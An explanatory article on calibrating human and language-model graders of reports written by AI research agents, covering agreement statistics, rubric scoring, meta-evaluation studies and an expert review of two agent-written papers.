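# Calibrating the graders of research written by AI agents

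## What is graded, who grades it and what calibration means

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches for material over many steps and writes up what it finds. The result may be a literature summary, a market scan or a scientific paper. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in which a lead agent, which runs on a large language model (LLM), plans the work and hands parts of it to other agents that search in parallel. The lead agent then combines their findings, and a separate agent attaches citations to the claims.

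A programmer can run tests on code, but no test settles whether a summary of evidence is good, so people or other language models have to grade it. Both make mistakes and disagree with one another, and their standards may change unnoticed. Calibration means bringing a grader's scores into line with a reference.

In an invented example of work to be graded, a hospital manager asks an agent whether text-message reminders reduce missed outpatient appointments. The agent returns two pages that cite twelve studies. According to the summary, reminders cut missed appointments from 20% to 15% in the largest trial, while two smaller trials found no effect. The agent recommends that the hospital start sending reminders.

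### What a program can check, and where judgment begins

The figures are the easiest part to check. If the cited trial has 15% in a table, a program can confirm the match. Even this can go wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) describes a case from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published results, in which the scoring code marked "96.12" as an error because it expected "96.124991…".

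A program can also check whether a cited source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) collected the web links in the outputs of ten models and agents, requested each page, and looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It counted a dead link as fabricated if the archive had no copy from any date, and as ordinary decay otherwise. By this test, 3% to 13% of links were fabricated, depending on the model. The archive has gaps, so some real pages may have been counted as fabricated. A Google research agent had the highest fabrication rate, 13.3%, but also one of the top quality scores on the benchmark that supplied the reports. For scholarly references, *CiteAudit* (2026) checks more than the link by comparing the title, authors, venue and year with outside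 records.

A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. Checking this means reading the source, which an automated grader (a language model prompted to score another system's output, often called an LLM judge) can attempt. *Thomson* (2026) describes a working routine in which a program fetches the sources cited in the same paragraph as a claim, and a language model decides whether their text entails the claim. The routine leaves out any source it cannot fetch. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures for such checks. Citation precision is the share of citations that fully or partly support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. If the reminder summary makes 20 claims and its citations fully support 17 of them, its citation recall is 85%.

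All of these checks start from the text of the two pages, which won't mention a large trial that the agent never found. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated graders that can use tools, identifies this as the limit of ordinary automated graders, which score a fixed text and cannot search for evidence missing from it. A grader that can search may do better on omissions, but someone still has to decide which omissions matter.

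Fair weighting is even harder to grade. The summary covers the two trials that found no effect in a single clause. Whether that is enough depends on how large and careful the trials were, and on whether their patients resemble the hospital's. A report's polish doesn't show whether it weighs the evidence fairly. *PseudoBench* (2026) had three automated graders and one human score 100 agent-written reports on pseudoscientific claims, and all four rated the reports high on both quality and persuasiveness for the misleading claim. Finally, usefulness depends on the reader. The manager may need to know what the messages cost, which a study of attendance doesn't have to mention.

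*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in literature reviews, where an automated grader without expert examples agreed with experts more on coverage of the literature than on structure or suggestions for research. The paper describes the structure of a good review as "an argument about what the field is", which a grader can agree or disagree with but cannot look up.

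### Three kinds of grader

Anthropic's guide sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human, with these strengths and weaknesses:

| Grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-based (a program) | Text matching, pass/fail tests, checks on the final result | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; lacks nuance; of limited use on subjective tasks |
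| Model-based (an automated grader) | Rubric scoring, comparison of two outputs, comparison with a reference answer, several models together | Flexible, scalable, captures nuance, handles open-ended text | Scores vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration with human graders |
| Human | Expert review, crowdsourced judgment, spot checks | "Gold standard" quality; matches the judgment of expert users; supplies the reference for model-based graders | Expensive, slow, often needs many experts |

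The "gold standard" entry needs a qualification from the same guide. The guide defines a good test task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, then explains why research tasks often fall short. A market scan, due diligence for an acquisition and a scientific report call for different standards, and a two-page brief for a manager would fail as a systematic review. Experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive. The reference material changes, so a summary that was complete in March may lack an important trial by June. A long, open-ended output also has more room for mistakes than a short answer, and *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the output of research agents at 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

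The guide's remedy is to combine graders. One check confirms that the retrieved sources support the claims, another that the answer includes the key facts, and a third that the sources are authoritative, not just the first the search returned. The guide recommends grading with code where possible, with language models where necessary, and with people sparingly, for validation. People are useful partly because they notice problems that no check covers. Human testers of Anthropic's research system saw that early versions tended to choose web pages built to rank high in search engines over academic PDFs. The company then added rules on source quality to the agents' prompts.

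Anthropic's own publications differ on whether one model call should grade every dimension. In 2025 the company reported that a single call scoring accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and tool use together was the most consistent method and the closest to human judgment. Its 2026 guide suggests a separate call for each dimension. Neither text gives agreement figures for research outputs, so a team choosing between the two methods would have to compare both with its own experts' judgments.

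### Scores, preferences and rubric items

Graders can express a verdict in several forms, and each loses something.

An absolute score puts one output on a scale. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts independently rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality, and the average of their ratings served as the reference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses expert scores from 0 to 100 on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. Absolute scores are easy to average and to track over time, but a 7 has no fixed meaning, so one expert may give a 7 to a report that another would give a 5.

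In a pairwise preference, a grader compares two drafts instead of scoring each on a scale. Zhao and colleagues showed experts two anonymous drafts on the same topic, side by side and in random order, and let them choose A, B, a tie or "both bad". To rank the systems, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The model gives every system a strength *s* so that system *i* beats system *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). These strengths are relative, so a hospital that learns that its reminder summary beat four others still does not know whether it can act on the summary. The "both bad" option is worth keeping for this reason.

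Rubric items split the verdict into small questions. Sharma and colleagues wrote 20 to 43 items for each of 101 research prompts and gave each item a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5, positive or negative, mark mandatory items, and negative weights penalise errors. The grader decides whether the output satisfies each item (1), partly satisfies it (0.5) or does not (0), and the score is

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights.

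Suppose the reminder summary is graded on four weighted items. It states the main effect correctly (weight 5), partly discusses the trials that found no effect (weight 4), separates text messages from phone calls (weight 2) and recommends something the evidence does not cover (weight −3). With half credit for the partly satisfied item, the score is (5 + 2 + 2 − 3) / 11, or about 0.55. Under a yes-or-no scheme that counts "partly" as "no", the same summary gets 4 / 11, or 0.36. Even if each item looks objective, a rubric moves much of the judgment to the person who writes it, because that person chooses the weights and decides what partial credit is worth.

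### Two meanings of calibration

Because research quality is subjective, Anthropic's guide advises teams to calibrate LLM-based rubrics frequently against expert judgment. It does not specify how frequently, and elsewhere it says that occasional human review is enough once the system is robust. Much of the cost of grading research depends on how far a programme can safely reduce human review.

Calibrating an automated grader means having it and experts score the same sample, finding where their scores differ, changing the grader's instructions or examples, and checking again on outputs not used in making the changes. Zhao and colleagues did a version of this. They kept the same language model but showed it earlier comparisons, the experts' votes on them, and research gaps taken from human-written drafts, and its agreement with experts rose.

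Without calibration, a report's score can depend heavily on which model grades it. In *Not Worth Another Token* (2026), reports by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini got an overall score of 91.5 when the same model graded them and 47.7 when GPT-5 mini did. The paper therefore treats its quality scores as comparisons under one fixed grader. This is sound for ranking systems, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether a report is good enough to use.

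Calibration also means bringing human raters into line with one another and with their own earlier standards. Hwang and colleagues found that experts given the same criteria differ in their "internal calibration" of what makes a good answer. One expert's overall preferences followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether citations backed the claims. A rater may also be consistently harsher than colleagues (severity) or change standards over the months (drift), and measurement theory has models for separating both effects from the quality of the work.

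Medical researchers distinguish inter-rater reliability, which is agreement between different raters, from intra-rater reliability, which is one rater's consistency over time. *Translation and Population-Based Validation of the Arabic Version*, which studied a test of physical balance, repeated its examinations after 7 to 10 days. A patient's balance can change in that time, but the text of a report stays the same, so if a rater gives the same report (an anchor) a different score in June than in January, the difference comes from the rater. However, a rater who recognises the report may repeat the old score from memory.

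Calibration has to start with the human panel, because an automated grader adopts whatever standard the panel has. Suppose the hospital's panel grows more lenient between January and June, and the team then recalibrates its automated grader to the June scores. New summaries will get higher grades even though the agents have not improved, and agreement between the panel and the automated grader will look excellent throughout.

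The meaning of "calibrated to experts" also depends on who the experts are. The "experts" who wrote the items for Sharma and colleagues had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and worked in domains they knew, but they were not specialists in each topic. Zhao and colleagues matched researchers to topics within their field. In one experiment, Hwang and colleagues had experts grade answers to questions those experts had written.

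### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs to which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two experts each grade 100 reports, each passes 80, and they agree on 84:

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Expert A fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement of 84% sounds high, but two people who passed 80% of reports at random would also agree often. Both would pass a report with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance alone yields 68%. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

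kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5.

The experts achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. The table shows that, of the 28 reports that at least one expert failed, both experts failed only 12.

Kappa depends on how common positive ratings are, as *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of tumour images, points out. If each expert had passed 90 reports and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa about 0.11. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives several definitions, including one in which each rater tosses a fair coin. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa for the table above is 0.68 instead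 of 0.5. Verbal labels for kappa deserve little weight. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement between observers, uses the customary bands, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", but acknowledges that they are arbitrary. For scales with more than two steps, weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

Other forms of score need other measures:

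- Rank correlation (Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient) measures how far two graders put the outputs in the same order, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed, and does not register a grader who scores everything two points too high.
- The intraclass correlation coefficient, for numerical scores, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs and not from the raters or from noise. It can describe one rater or a panel's average, and the gap may be wide: *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, in which listeners rated recordings, reports 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average.
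- Macro-F1, common for rubric items, combines precision and recall for each verdict separately and then averages over the verdicts, so that a rare "fail" counts as much as a common "pass".

With expert A as the reference, the table gives an F1 of 0.9 for passes and 0.6 for fails, so the macro-F1 is 0.75. Sharma and colleagues call values of 0.72 to 0.76 "substantial agreement", so the same 100 pairs of verdicts would be "substantial" by their usage and "moderate" on the customary scale for kappa.

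## Agreement studies: automated graders compared with experts

A meta-evaluation tests a grading method by comparing its scores with expert grades of the same outputs. In published studies of research reports, agreement ranges from about 50% to almost 99%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies count as agreement.

### Five experts and six research systems

Hwang and colleagues examined the automated grader of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real questions about computer science. The grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on citation precision and citation recall, both defined above, and on answer recall and answer relevance. A language model lists the necessary points for each question, and answer recall is the share of those points that the report covers. Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question. The final score is the average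 of the four.

Five paid experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, ranked reports for comparison with the grader. For each of 200 questions, two of the experts read reports by three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each question gave three pairs of reports to compare, for a total of 600 pairs. The grader's scores almost never tie exactly, so the researchers counted small differences as ties, with a cut-off chosen to make the grader tie about as often as the experts did.

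The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs. A pair has three possible outcomes (either report wins, or they tie), so if the outcomes were equally common, guessing would produce about 33% agreement and kappa would be roughly 0.3. In many of the disagreements, one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs get half credit. That cannot be right as described, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% of pairs would raise agreement only to 77.5%. Full credit would fit the figure, and would mean that the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

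The grader agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, close to the experts' rate of agreement with each other. When both experts gave the same verdict, the grader agreed with them 62.4% of the time. The average of the four scores did better than any single score. Answer relevance alone matched expert preferences on only 34.5% of pairs, about the same as guessing.

The grader agreed with the experts more closely on the ranking of whole systems (Kendall's rank correlation of 0.40) than on individual reports (0.25). This would be expected if many of the grader's errors are specific to a report, since such errors partly cancel when a system's scores are averaged over many questions. Still, six systems form only 15 pairs, and reversing one pair moves the system correlation by 0.13. Much of the disagreement over systems came from Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the experts placed fifth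 and the grader placed second. Without Elicit, the system correlation rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues suspect that their reformatting of the reports, meant to hide which system wrote them, made Elicit's harder to follow. They may be right, but they identified the problem after seeing the results, so the higher figures are better treated as evidence about the cause of the disagreement than as a measure of the grader's performance.

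The choice of model made little difference. When the researchers reran the benchmark with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do somewhat better, but no grader can agree with both experts when they disagree.

### Near-experts and deep experts

In the second part of the study, the experts graded the four qualities directly before ranking the reports, because a medal doesn't show why an expert liked one. They ticked irrelevant passages, rated completeness on a five-point scale, and checked five to eight central claims against the cited evidence.

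They did this in two settings. In the near-expert setting, the four computer scientists each took five benchmark questions in or near their own field, which gave 60 pairs of reports. In the deep-expert setting, each of the five experts wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and graded the answers, for a total of 75 pairs.

Asking experts to rate individual criteria directly gave different results from asking for their overall preferences. The grader's answer-recall score matched near-experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but it matched their ratings of completeness on 58.3%. For deep experts, the figures were 25.3% and 60.0%. The experts' preferences depended largely on things other than completeness, so comparing the score only with those preferences would have wrongly suggested that the grader could not measure completeness.

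The grader agreed more with near-experts than with deep experts, even though one might expect people who know a topic better to make fewer mistakes and so agree more with a good grader. Its overall score matched the preferences of near-experts on 65.0% of pairs and those of deep experts on 57.3%, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.25. When the experts graded the four qualities directly, the rank correlation was again higher with near-experts for each quality and for the average.

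Hwang and colleagues' explanation is that a language model's knowledge is enough to estimate how a researcher from the general area would assess a report, but a specialist also has particular expectations about which studies the report should cite and how firmly they must support a claim. The citation recall scores fit this explanation, with agreement falling from 63.3% for near-experts to 53.3% for deep experts. The answer relevance scores fit it less well, since agreement rose from 43.3% to 54.7%.

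In a follow-up, the researchers studied how experts respond when they learn that the grader disagrees with them. They took the ten reports with the largest disagreements from each setting, highlighted 151 passages whose relevance the expert and grader had judged differently, and showed the grader's reasons where it had given any. The expert could keep the original verdict, switch to the grader's or call the difference subjective. Experts in both settings kept their verdicts 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the grader's verdict more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective. So the grader may agree more with near-experts partly because they were unsure of their own verdicts.

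This evidence is suggestive at best. The gap between 65.0% (of 60 pairs) and 57.3% (of 75 pairs) is smaller than its standard error, which is about 8 points even if all the pairs are independent. The questions also differed between the settings, one system had to be replaced, and the mathematician took part only in the second setting. The difference in switching is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats 151 verdicts from at most five people as independent. I would not be surprised if a larger study found a smaller gap, or none.

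The differences between individual experts are easier to see and matter at least as much. The experts weighted the same criteria differently. Their preferences generally rose with the grader's citation scores, but one expert was a clear exception. Qualities outside the four scores, such as organisation, flow and background, also influenced the experts to different degrees.

Suppose the hospital's agent produces two drafts on text-message reminders. The first covers more trials, and the second supports each claim better. An expert who cares most about coverage prefers the first, and one who checks citations prefers the second. Both experts may be consistent, yet a grader that picks a winner can agree with only one of them. Clearer instructions might reduce such differences if the hospital decides which quality matters more, but more careful reading would not.

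### Checking one rubric item at a time

Rubric items require less judgment, and agreement on them is generally higher. Sharma and colleagues had nine annotators grade 303 reports against the rubrics described earlier and compared their verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a two-level scale (satisfied or not), macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the grader and the system that wrote the report. With "partly satisfied" as a third level, it was between 0.53 and 0.57.

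*DRBench Pro* also found that automated graders agreed less with human-reviewed labels on a three-level scale than on a two-level one. The graders judged whether reports covered relations between two entities, using items drawn from Wikipedia. On 3,695 judgments from 12 reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 was 0.893 with two levels and 0.806 with three. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell much further, from 0.865 to 0.630.

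A middle category gives graders a second boundary to disagree on, and it counts for a third of the macro-F1 even if it is rare. Both projects merged "partly" with "not satisfied" for the two-level scale, which removed every dispute between those two verdicts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. Their results support the added ambiguity better than the lack of benefit. Partial credit carries information about the report, and without it the reminder summary in the earlier example dropped from 0.55 to 0.36.

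The wording of the rubric items also had a large effect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, adding short examples to each item, such as a relevant study or policy, raised two-level macro-F1 by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the items lowered it by 19 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues think the longer wording changed the experts' meaning and emphasis. A team that has a model rewrite its rubric should therefore repeat the comparison with experts.

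Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *FinResearchBench II*. They collected 104 questions from users of a financial research service and had ten commercial products answer each one. Language models wrote 14,450 yes-or-no rubric items from the reports, such as whether a report discusses a particular risk. Three financial analysts with about ten years of experience each and a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) graded a sample of 4,052 item-report pairs.

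A model and an analyst gave the same verdict 84.8% of the time on average (kappa 0.694), compared with 81.1% for two analysts (kappa 0.622). On this basis, Luan and colleagues let the three models screen the full set of items without people. They kept an item if the three models agreed with one another on each of the ten reports and at least one report received a different verdict from the rest. Only 2,600 items, or 18%, met both conditions.

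The screening makes the benchmark reproducible but also changes what it measures. Across repeated runs of one model, 10.0% of verdicts changed on items about insight, compared with 6.9% on items about following instructions. Requiring unanimous verdicts is therefore likely to remove more of the items about insight. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that being reproducible and informative doesn't prove that each "gold" item is correct.

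### Scoring whole reports

More detailed criteria do not necessarily bring a grader's scores closer to those of experts. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DEER*. Two experts in the relevant field independently rated each of 45 reports, and five language models graded the same reports. The models first judged only overall quality. The researchers then added broad dimensions such as analytical soundness, then a fixed list of 101 detailed rubric items, and finally guidance that an expert had written for the specific task.

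The average correlation with the experts' scores (Pearson's *r*) rose from 0.63 to 0.66 with the dimensions, fell to 0.64 with the detailed items, and rose to 0.73 with the guidance. The 101 extra items brought no apparent gain, but the drop is too small to show that they did harm, given the differences among the five models (standard deviation 0.12). The guidance also made the models more consistent with one another, raising Krippendorff's alpha from 0.33 to 0.55. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters.

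Han and colleagues produced this guidance by having an expert list, for each task, what an adequate report must contain, as statements that a grader can check against the text. A second expert from the same field then reviewed the list. For the hospital's question, the list might require the summary to mention a certain large trial and to separate text messages from phone calls. With a general rubric, the grader has to judge whether the report covers the important evidence, and it can't do that well if it doesn't know what the important evidence is. The improvement therefore depends on expert work for every new task. Experts spend less time grading reports and more time writing instructions, which saves time overall if many systems answer the same question but not much if each question arrives once.

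A method's agreement with experts also depends on how it combines its verdicts on individual items. For the 72 expert-rated reports in *DRBench Pro*, counting the satisfied items gave a Spearman rank correlation of 0.597 with the experts' ratings of overall quality. A formula that accounts for each item's research direction and whether related items are also covered gave 0.833 from the same verdicts.

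In the smallest study, *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could rank research reports from an automated pipeline. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports without knowing which method had produced them, and five people judged each of ten pairs. The model agreed with individual participants on 68% of the 50 judgments, while two participants judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The model also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The researchers conclude that it follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical individual does, which is one of the stronger claims in these studies. However, the 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the participants' own 58%.

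| Study | Design | Unit graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, preferences | Five experts, six systems, 600 pairs, each judged twice | Preference between two whole reports, ties allowed | Grader and experts 51.6%; experts with each other 55.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues, citations | 15 researchers, 80 claims | Whether the cited sources fully support a claim | Grader and researchers 69% |
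| Sharma and colleagues | Nine annotators, 303 reports, three graders | One rubric item | Macro-F1 0.72–0.76 on two levels, 0.53–0.57 on three |
| *DRBench Pro*, items | 3,695 judgments on 12 reports, three graders | One rubric item | Macro-F1 0.84–0.89 on two levels, 0.63–0.81 on three |
| *DRBench Pro*, reports | 72 reports, average of three experts | Whole report, scored from 1 to 10 | Kendall's correlation 0.70–0.75 |
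| Luan and colleagues | Three analysts, three models, 4,052 verdicts each | One yes-or-no item on one report | Kappa 0.694 between models and analysts; 0.622 between analysts |
| Han and colleagues, with guidance | 45 reports, two experts each, five graders | Whole report | Pearson's *r* 0.73 with experts; 0.81 between experts |
| Artiles and colleagues | 50 participants, ten pairs | Preference between two whole reports | Grader and participants 68%; participants with each other 58% |

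### Why the figures run from 50% to over 90%

In the verdicts that Luan and colleagues collected, the agreement rate depends heavily on how it is calculated, even with the same graders. One model and one analyst agree 84.8% of the time. The majority of the models and the majority of the analysts agree 90.4% of the time, because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual errors. Agreement rises to 98.67% on the 2,867 verdicts where both panels were unanimous. This last figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, excludes the 29% of the sample in which at least one model or analyst disagreed with the rest of their panel.

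The unit graded also affects agreement. Whether a report mentions a certain risk is a narrower question than which of two reports is better, which requires the expert to weigh one quality against another. In the near-expert and deep-expert settings of the citation checks by Hwang and colleagues, the experts and the grader chose different claims to check, which explains part of their disagreement. When 15 researchers in AI and language processing later assessed the same claims as the grader, they agreed with it on 69% of claims and 75% of individual citations.

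Ties, by contrast, lower the measured agreement under a strict count like the one behind the 55.0%, which treats a tie from one grader and a narrow preference from the other as a full disagreement. Studies that force a choice record no ties. Comparing percentages from the two kinds of study is therefore of little use unless both also report agreement corrected for chance.

The choice of systems can even reverse the comparison between grader and experts. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their results for subsets of the six systems:

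| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Grader and experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best, which are close in quality | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

When the two best systems are compared, the grader's agreement with the experts is 12 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other. When the best system is compared with the worst, it is almost 11 points higher. Including an obviously weak system in a benchmark will therefore make its grader look better, so results on systems of similar quality are more useful for choosing between two good agents. In Hwang and colleagues' overview of other benchmarks, the experts' agreement with each other on preferences ranges from 68% to 84% in the studies that report it as a percentage, and those studies compared only three or four systems.

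Some figures also benefit from testing the grader on the same data used to tune or choose it. DeepResearch-ReportEval, for which the same overview lists 61.1% agreement, tuned its grading prompts on the reports that it used for the test. *DRBench Pro* compared three models on its 3,695 human-reviewed labels, chose the best, and reported that model's result on the same labels. This probably inflated the figure only a little, because there were just three candidates. Tuning a prompt over many rounds can inflate a figure a good deal, because each round fits the prompt more closely to the peculiarities of a few dozen reports.

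People who see the machine's verdict first are not an independent check either. The DualGraph study reported 97.5% agreement, but it asked people to endorse a machine's reasoning instead of grading independently. The 151 disputed passages suggest how such a procedure raises agreement. Experts had already graded these passages themselves, yet after seeing the grader's answer they kept to their own verdict in only about one case in six. In the rest, they switched to the grader's answer or accepted it as a defensible alternative. Someone who starts from the machine's answer has even less reason to object.

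### Can a grader that agrees as well as an expert replace one?

Several of these studies support the inference that a grader can take experts' place because it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. Luan and colleagues draw this inference explicitly for screening rubric items, though they add that they do not intend it as a universal claim.

Research reports have no answer key, so the best available standard for a new grader is how another qualified person would have graded. A hospital that adds a fourth expert to a panel doesn't require that expert to agree with the other three more than they agree among themselves, and it seems unfair to require more of a model. On this test, models did better than a typical expert in the studies by Luan and colleagues and by Artiles and colleagues, and only slightly worse in the full comparison by Hwang and colleagues. A model can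 also grade every report, while an expert has time for only a sample. If the alternative is one tired expert reading a tenth of the reports, the model's scores may well be more useful.

However, the result depends on the measure, even within one study. In *DEER*, the guided models agreed with the experts on which of two reports was better 84% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. But the models' scores correlated less strongly with the experts' scores (0.73) than the experts' scores did with each other (0.81).

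The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose that for every pair of reports there is a consensus answer, and that each expert independently gives it with probability *p*. Two experts agree if both give it or neither does:

agreement between experts = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If a grader gives the consensus answer with probability *g*, its agreement with a single expert is

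agreement of grader and expert = *gp* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*).

The 58% agreement that Artiles and colleagues found between participants corresponds to *p* = 0.7. A grader that always gave the consensus answer would then agree with individual participants 70% of the time, and one with *g* = 0.95 would agree 68% of the time, the observed figure. Any grader with *g* above 0.7 would agree with participants more often than they agree with each other. Real judgments won't follow this model exactly, since some pairs are harder than others and more than one verdict may be defensible. But under this model, the test shows that the grader is at least as close to the consensus as the average expert, though not whether the consensus is right.

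This matters most for faults that few people notice. Suppose three experts and an automated grader each pass or fail 100 summaries. Ten of the summaries omit an important trial. In each of these ten cases, exactly one expert knows the trial and fails the summary, and the other two experts and the grader pass it. On the remaining 90, any two of the four agree 80% of the time. The agreement figures are then:

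- On the ten faulty summaries, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, so expert agreement is 33%. The grader agrees with two experts out of three, or 67%.
- Over all 100 summaries, the experts agree with each other 75.3% of the time, and the grader agrees with them 78.7% of the time.

The grader scores higher than the experts because it missed all ten faults. It would also match the majority in all ten cases. Whether the hospital loses anything by replacing its panel with the grader depends on how the panel works. If the experts only vote, they pass the ten summaries too, so the hospital loses nothing. If they talk, the one who knows the trial can name it, the others can look it up, and the panel fails the summary. Averaging the votes in an agreement study doesn't show which kind of panel the hospital has.

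Several findings suggest that real graders share such blind spots, though how often is less certain. In the citation check by Hwang and colleagues, 85% of the disputes over whether a claim was fully supported arose because the grader rated it fully supported and the researcher did not. On 80 claims, that is about 21 disputes in which the grader was more lenient and 4 in which it was stricter, which would put its citation recall about 20 points above the researchers'. If the leniency is the same for all systems, it doesn't affect their ranking, but it seriously weakens a rule such as "accept any summary with a citation recall above 90%".

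Adding more models gives less protection than adding more people. Hwang and colleagues tried models from three companies as graders, yet the models' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92. In the study by Luan and colleagues, the three models were unanimous on 85% of the sample and the three analysts on 77%. On 569 verdicts, all the models agreed while the analysts were divided. These may include cases where an analyst made a mistake and the models were right, and cases where an analyst had knowledge that the models lacked, but the count alone can't separate the two.

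Rubrics that come from the graded reports, like those of Luan and colleagues, have a related weakness. If all ten products overlook the same fact, the rubric is unlikely to cover it, and agreement on the existing items won't reveal the gap. The guidance in *DEER* is the better remedy here, because its experts wrote down what a report should contain without starting from what the systems had produced. The guidance also improved agreement, and the size of the improvement is evidence that the unguided models were missing things experts look for.

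I think the studies justify replacing experts with automated graders only for applying rubric items that experts have written and tested, and for ranking systems that differ clearly in quality. Neither *DEER* nor the work by Hwang and colleagues supports leaving the decision on a single important report to the grader. The correlation of 0.25 for individual reports is too low for that, even allowing for disagreement among the experts.

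A more informative study would report the disagreements, as Hwang and colleagues recommend, instead of averaging them. It could also have a specialist settle each one without seeing which verdict came from the machine or what reasons it gave. The most useful cases are reports that one expert failed but the automated grader and most of the panel passed. If the specialist mostly sides with the majority, the case for replacing experts with the grader becomes much stronger. If the lone expert is often right, the hospital learns which faults the grader misses and can write guidance for them or keep sending such reports to people.

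## Case reports: experts review whole papers written by agents

Unlike agreement rates, detailed expert reviews show what a careful reader finds wrong with a paper. These reviews take so much time that the best-documented set covers only two papers.

### Two papers graded by people who had worked on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two papers that people had written but not yet published. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. An essay by members of the team, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), credits the idea to co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute.

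The design has two advantages over sending agents' papers to a conference. First, the reviewers have spent months on the question, whereas conference reviewers are often short of time, poorly matched to the paper and in disagreement with one another. Second, the number of attempts is known, whereas a developer can easily generate many papers, submit them to conferences and report only the acceptances.

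One question was whether a language model's "personas", meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone has the correct answers.

Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, further credit for computing hardware, a virtual machine and open access to the web. The team intervened three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The extra day and the rewrite can only have helped the agents.

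Both papers failed clearly:

| Criterion | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the persona paper and objected mainly to how the agent had set up its tests. The agent had picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results did not extend to a set of ten. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words from a list associated with it. A model that had learned only the vocabulary would score well, so the measure may be circular. The agent also conceded in the paper that its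 method was no better than an existing one of equal capacity, and Africa could not see what practical problem it solved.

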